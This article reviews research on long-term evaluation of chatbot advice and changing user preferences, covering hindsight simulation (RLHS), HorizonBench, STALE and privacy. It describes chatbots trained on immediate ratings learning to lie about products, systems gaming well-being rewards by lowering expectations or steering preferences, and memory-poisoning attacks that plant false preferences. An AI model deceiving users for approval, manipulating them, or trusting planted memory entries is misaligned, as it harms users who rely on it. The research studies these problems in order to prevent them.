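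The trial shows that the method is feasible, since people rated answers twice and sometimes had good reasons for revising their ratings. One participant confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, one of whom pointed out that the policy no longer applied. Another discussed a school project with a chatbot, read several research papers, and then raised their ratings of the chatbot's accuracy and relevance.

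However, the trial cannot show how common such revisions are. The participants were regular chatbot users, 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, and a follow-up happened only if there was a matching email. An email on the same topic also doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice. The trial had no comparison group that rated answers again after a similar delay without a related event. Some ratings would have changed anyway, as people's answers did in the retest studies, and ratings that start near the top of a five-point scale have more room to fall than to rise.

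### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be unethical to let a chatbot give thousands of people bad advice to find out how they felt afterwards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the outcomes instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters the simulated outcome of the advice before they give feedback.

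Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper rates the chatbot straight after the conversation, so the rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out:

foresight value = Σ P(s | the shopper's beliefs) · U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having or lacking 8K resolution, and U(s) is how good the purchase would be in that state. Suppose buying a television with 8K resolution is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the shopper might be 90% sure of it and expect a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot admits that none of the televisions has it, the shopper buys nothing and expects 0. The shopper therefore rates the lie higher, and training on these ratings rewards lying.

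In hindsight simulation, a model with its own information about the products first works out what would happen after the shopper's decision. The rating then reflects

hindsight value = Σ P(s | the simulator's information) · U(s)

If the simulator has data showing that the television lacks 8K resolution, the lie now earns −1 and the honest answer still earns 0. The simulator does not use the chatbot's claims, so raising false hopes does not increase the chatbot's reward. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulator makes mistakes. But a chatbot could still learn to steer shoppers towards products that the simulator overrates.

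The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice, using a larger Llama model to play both the user and the simulator. As they trained a shopping assistant on immediate feedback, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while their purchases got worse. They then tested two shopping assistants with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

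| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual outcome, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The outcome score is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one. Liang and colleagues measured regret by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the product. A developer who collected only first ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

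The researchers told participants what to want in this experiment, so nobody's preferences changed. The second rating was better because participants had learned a fact about the product. Simulating whether a television has a certain feature is also much easier than simulating whether someone will be glad they changed careers. Simulating the career change would require predicting how the person's preferences will develop, which is what the developer was trying to find out.

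### When a later rating is better informed

A later rating deserves more weight if the person has since learned something relevant to their original purpose. The shopper wanted 8K resolution all along, and the employee always wanted the current policy, so their second ratings are better judgments by the same standard.

But people can also lower a rating because they have forgotten the conversation or are in a bad mood. Some will blame good advice for bad luck, for example when a well-chosen restaurant has an off night. Others will have changed their standard. Someone who asked for a week of museums in March but wants a beach by June may rate the same plan 5 and then 2, and both ratings could be right at the time. The chatbot may also have caused the change in standard, as when Bob approves of having become a conspiracy theorist.

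Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable all along. A developer could separate some of these causes by asking both how well the answer served the person's purpose at the time and whether they would want the same kind of answer now. A low score on the first question suggests a bad answer, while a low score on the second alone suggests a change in preference. Asking what the person has learned since would also help, although people may make up reasons afterwards.

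A comparison group can show whether the delay alone lowers ratings. Liang and colleagues' study partly provides one, since people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight gave nearly the same average rating both times. This suggests that asking people again after a few minutes doesn't by itself make them more critical.

Later ratings also depend on who gets to see an outcome. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information. A chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would not lose points in the second rating, because they would never learn what they had missed.

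### Inferring a change from past conversations

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations might notice that a user's preferences have changed without asking. Li and colleagues, who ran the 13-week survey of everyday preferences, built HorizonBench to test whether language models can do this. The benchmark contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with a six-month conversation history of about 4,300 messages.

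One simulated user owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she asks for comfort after a breakup and says she likes replies that tell stories. Over the next two months, her restaurant has a fire and wins a heritage award, and the program that generates her life changes her preference to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model must choose among five replies. The correct one gives her three steps to follow. Another tells an inspiring story, which would have suited her in September, and the other three match neither preference.

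Users mention the events that change their preferences without saying what they now prefer, although later conversations sometimes reveal it. When the user's earlier preference appears in the history, the options always include the outdated reply. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, the outdated one would account for 25% of its errors. The share was higher for all 25 models in the main test, averaging 29.2%, and the excess was statistically significant for 23 of them.

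This tendency is consistent, but it explains only a small part of the models' errors. On average, the models correctly answered 25.1% of questions about changed preferences and 27.9% of questions about unchanged ones, so they would have done badly even if the users' preferences had never changed.

Long histories are not the main cause of the tendency to choose outdated replies. In a version with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, the outdated reply made up 47.7% of errors.

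### How the choice of questions lowers the scores

The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. Ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, even though they could read the whole history. The below-chance scores result from how Li and colleagues selected the questions.

They gave each of 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the conversation history and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer just by picking the most sensible reply. If the five models had guessed at random, about a third of the questions would have survived (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), but only 9.4% did.

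The surviving questions tend to be ones where the correct reply looks worse than the alternatives to a reader who doesn't know the user. A model that fails to use the history and picks the reply that seems best in general will therefore do worse than chance. When the researchers also kept questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points. All 25 models still chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread.

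The 52.8% therefore does not estimate how often an assistant would serve a user's current preferences in ordinary use. The scores are more useful for comparing models, except for four that were at a disadvantage because they also helped select the questions. The researchers found the same pull towards outdated replies after excluding those four.

### Newer models and stated changes

The 25 models predate the leading systems of late 2026. Li and colleagues also tested two newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They gave each model the full history, then only the relevant conversations, then those conversations plus one sentence in which the user stated the new preference.

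| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon did considerably better than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 51.3% on all the questions about changed preferences. Removing irrelevant conversations helped neither model, so their main difficulty wasn't finding the evidence in a long text. Adding a sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. A paraphrase of that sentence without the key words worked almost as well, so the models weren't simply matching its words to words in the reply.

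Assistants with long conversation histories often search for a few relevant passages instead of reading everything. This made the older models less accurate, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by about ten points with a keyword search. The search looks for text that resembles the question, so it can miss a relevant conversation, such as one about a restaurant fire that contains nothing about how the owner likes to receive encouragement. It found the conversation about the relevant event for 18.5% of questions, while passages picked at random included it for 22.1%.

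People can usually infer someone's new preference when they are shown the event that changed it. Three annotators read the conversation about the event, along with the user's earlier preference, and chose the new preference from five possibilities. The majority picked the intended answer for 86.7% of 60 questions, and all three did so for 70%. An assistant has the harder job of noticing which event matters. Only 15% of life events in the benchmark change any preferences, so an assistant that assumed new preferences after every event would usually be wrong.

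An assistant could instead use events to decide when to ask. The answer to "Do you still like stories when you need encouragement?" would give it the sentence that helped both models. If real life resembled the benchmark, about six in seven events would change nothing, so the assistant should save the question for occasions when acting on an outdated preference would do real harm. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) similarly holds that an assistant's strategy should depend on how reliable a stored preference still is.

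### Other tests of assistant memory

Other benchmarks involve different kinds of change, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from HorizonBench.

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, which tests whether models can follow changing user profiles over many conversations. According to *PersonaVLM* (2026), some of PersonaMem's questions are about the user's latest preference, the full sequence of changes, or the reasons for them. *UserToolBench* (2026) adapted ten PersonaMem profiles to test whether models act on the latest preference when using software tools. GLM-5 got the whole sequence of actions right in 48.6% of tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 37.9% and GPT-5.4 in 30.1%. The test was small and preliminary, but it is closer to what an assistant does than answering multiple-choice questions.

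*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that emerge gradually and become more detailed, such as a traveller's taste in hotels. The best model answered 88.2% of the standard multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 97.75% for human experts. This is much higher than any score on HorizonBench, probably in part because a new detail in *PERMA* usually adds to what the user said before instead of overturning it. The assistants with separate memory systems did worse when unrelated conversations came between the relevant ones and the question, and when they had to write their own answers to requests that combined several topics. One system satisfied the simulated user at the first attempt in 54.8% of single-topic tasks and 30.6% of multi-topic ones.

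Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test whether models notice that later news has made an earlier memory invalid. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly overall. It did much better when the question drew attention to the possible change:

| Type of question | News about the same fact, such as a new home | News with indirect consequences, such as a broken leg |
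|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Asks for advice without mentioning the old fact | 71% | 55% |
| Wrongly assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% |

The same model could therefore have information that a user had stopped cycling and still write a maintenance plan for their daily ride when the request was worded as if they still cycled. Chao and colleagues built a prototype memory that checks old entries as soon as new information arrives and marks each one as current, outdated or uncertain. With this memory, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, although it still did poorly on requests for advice that didn't mention the old fact.

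A user with a broken leg can't cycle for now, but may love it as much as ever and want to start again in three months, so an assistant that deleted the preference would make a different mistake. *PACMI* (2026) argues for keeping outdated memories as historical records and checking other memories that depended on them. Keeping a record also lets the assistant ask about the old preference later. The scoring rules of *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) permit a brief mention of an old preference to explain why a newer one should guide the answer, but penalise an answer that gives the two equal weight.

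### What simulated users leave out

In HorizonBench, a language model generates both the life event and the new preference, so the correct answer is one model's version of a plausible result. A real restaurant owner might still want stories after a fire, or want them even more. The human survey helped set how often preferences change in the benchmark, but not which new preference follows which event.

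The simulated conversations also over-represent some uses of AI. About 26% involve emotional support, about 26% collaborative storytelling, and 22% romantic interactions, in line with data on AI companions. The preferences of people who use an assistant mostly for spreadsheets would change in different ways.

The histories are complete before the test begins, so the tested model cannot change what the user wants. A model could score 100% and still push real users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Simulating the user's reaction to the model would help only if the simulation captured how real people respond to influence.

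Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, list further weaknesses of simulated users. The users' simulated lives tend to become unrealistic over long periods, and a model that plays someone of a certain age or nationality may fall back on stereotypes. Simulated users are also unlikely to reveal risks that do not appear in the model's training data. Simulation can still be useful for studying situations that it would be wrong to put real people in, such as months of contact with a chatbot that encourages delusions.

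Mitchell and colleagues compare simulation with two ways of studying real people. Randomised trials can show that a chatbot caused a change, but they usually last only weeks, and people may behave differently when they know that researchers are reading their chats. Studies of ordinary use are less artificial and can cover much longer periods, but they can't easily separate the chatbot's effects from those of everything else in a person's life. Companies also own most of the usage data. Combining the three approaches makes sense because they have different weaknesses.

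They also want evaluations to account for the time between conversations. Ten references to depression in one conversation may reflect curiosity, whereas one a week for ten weeks may indicate a worsening problem. The two histories could contain the same number of words, so a system needs the dates to tell them apart.

### Burden and dropout

Answering repeated questions takes a lot of effort. Participants in the HorizonBench survey gave an average of 519 ratings each. BITE's users received $40 for two weeks, and up to $100 if they also completed daily check-ins and written answers. Few users of a free chatbot would do this much work without pay.

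A study that analyses only the people who finish could make preferences look more stable than they are. Someone who falls ill or has a baby is especially likely to abandon a survey, and their preferences may also be especially likely to change. The larger kidney study lost more than two-thirds of its participants to dropout and failed attention checks.

Surveying people repeatedly may also change their answers. One BITE participant said that the repeated surveys made them notice how often chatbots agreed with them, and they became more critical as a result. This may have been good for the participant, but it makes their later ratings a worse guide to how people judge chatbots when they aren't being surveyed. A developer could estimate the effect by surveying some users often and others only once, at the end.

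### Privacy and influence

To find out whether someone acted on a chatbot's advice, a developer has to know what they did next. BITE, a browser extension, reads the email a user has open in Gmail and keeps a list of the sites they visit. For each event, it asks permission to share the browsing history from that period, when the user already knows what the history contains. Most of the eight participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. All eight had volunteered to install the extension, so their attitudes to privacy are unlikely to be typical.

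Conversations can also reveal more than users meant to share when they consented. Mitchell and colleagues recommend techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to data before it leaves a person's device. The noise largely averages out across many users, so the technique suits studies of how a population changes. It is much less useful for an assistant that needs to know what one person wants.

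Long-term records also make it easier to influence people. A history of what someone wanted, when their preferences changed and what happened just before shows which events and arguments have swayed them. A shopping assistant could learn that a user gives up on saving money after a bad week at work. After such a week, it could remind them of their budget or send them offers.

Mitchell and colleagues propose using long-term measurements as training rewards, so that developers optimise for users' well-being over months instead of their immediate approval. This would correct some of the faults of immediate feedback. But a system trained to raise people's well-being scores a month later could do so either by helping them or by lowering their expectations until they report being content. It would have the same incentive to influence people as a system trained on real-time reward, and more information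 to use in doing so. It would be safer for an independent group to hold the long-term records and use them to check the system, without feeding them back into its training or memory.

Other people could also exploit an assistant's memory. *CAPTURE* (2026) examines attacks that plant false preferences in it, for instance to make the assistant favour a certain product. An assistant that always trusts the latest entry will accept these as readily as real changes. The proposed system can hold back a suspicious change or ask the user about it. On HorizonBench, which contains no attacks, the system revised outdated beliefs almost as accurately as a method that favours recent entries (78% compared with 79%), even though it couldn't ask the simulated users anything. Caution therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when changes are real. But checking with the user would not help if the assistant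 itself had changed the user's preferences, because the user would sincerely confirm the new ones.
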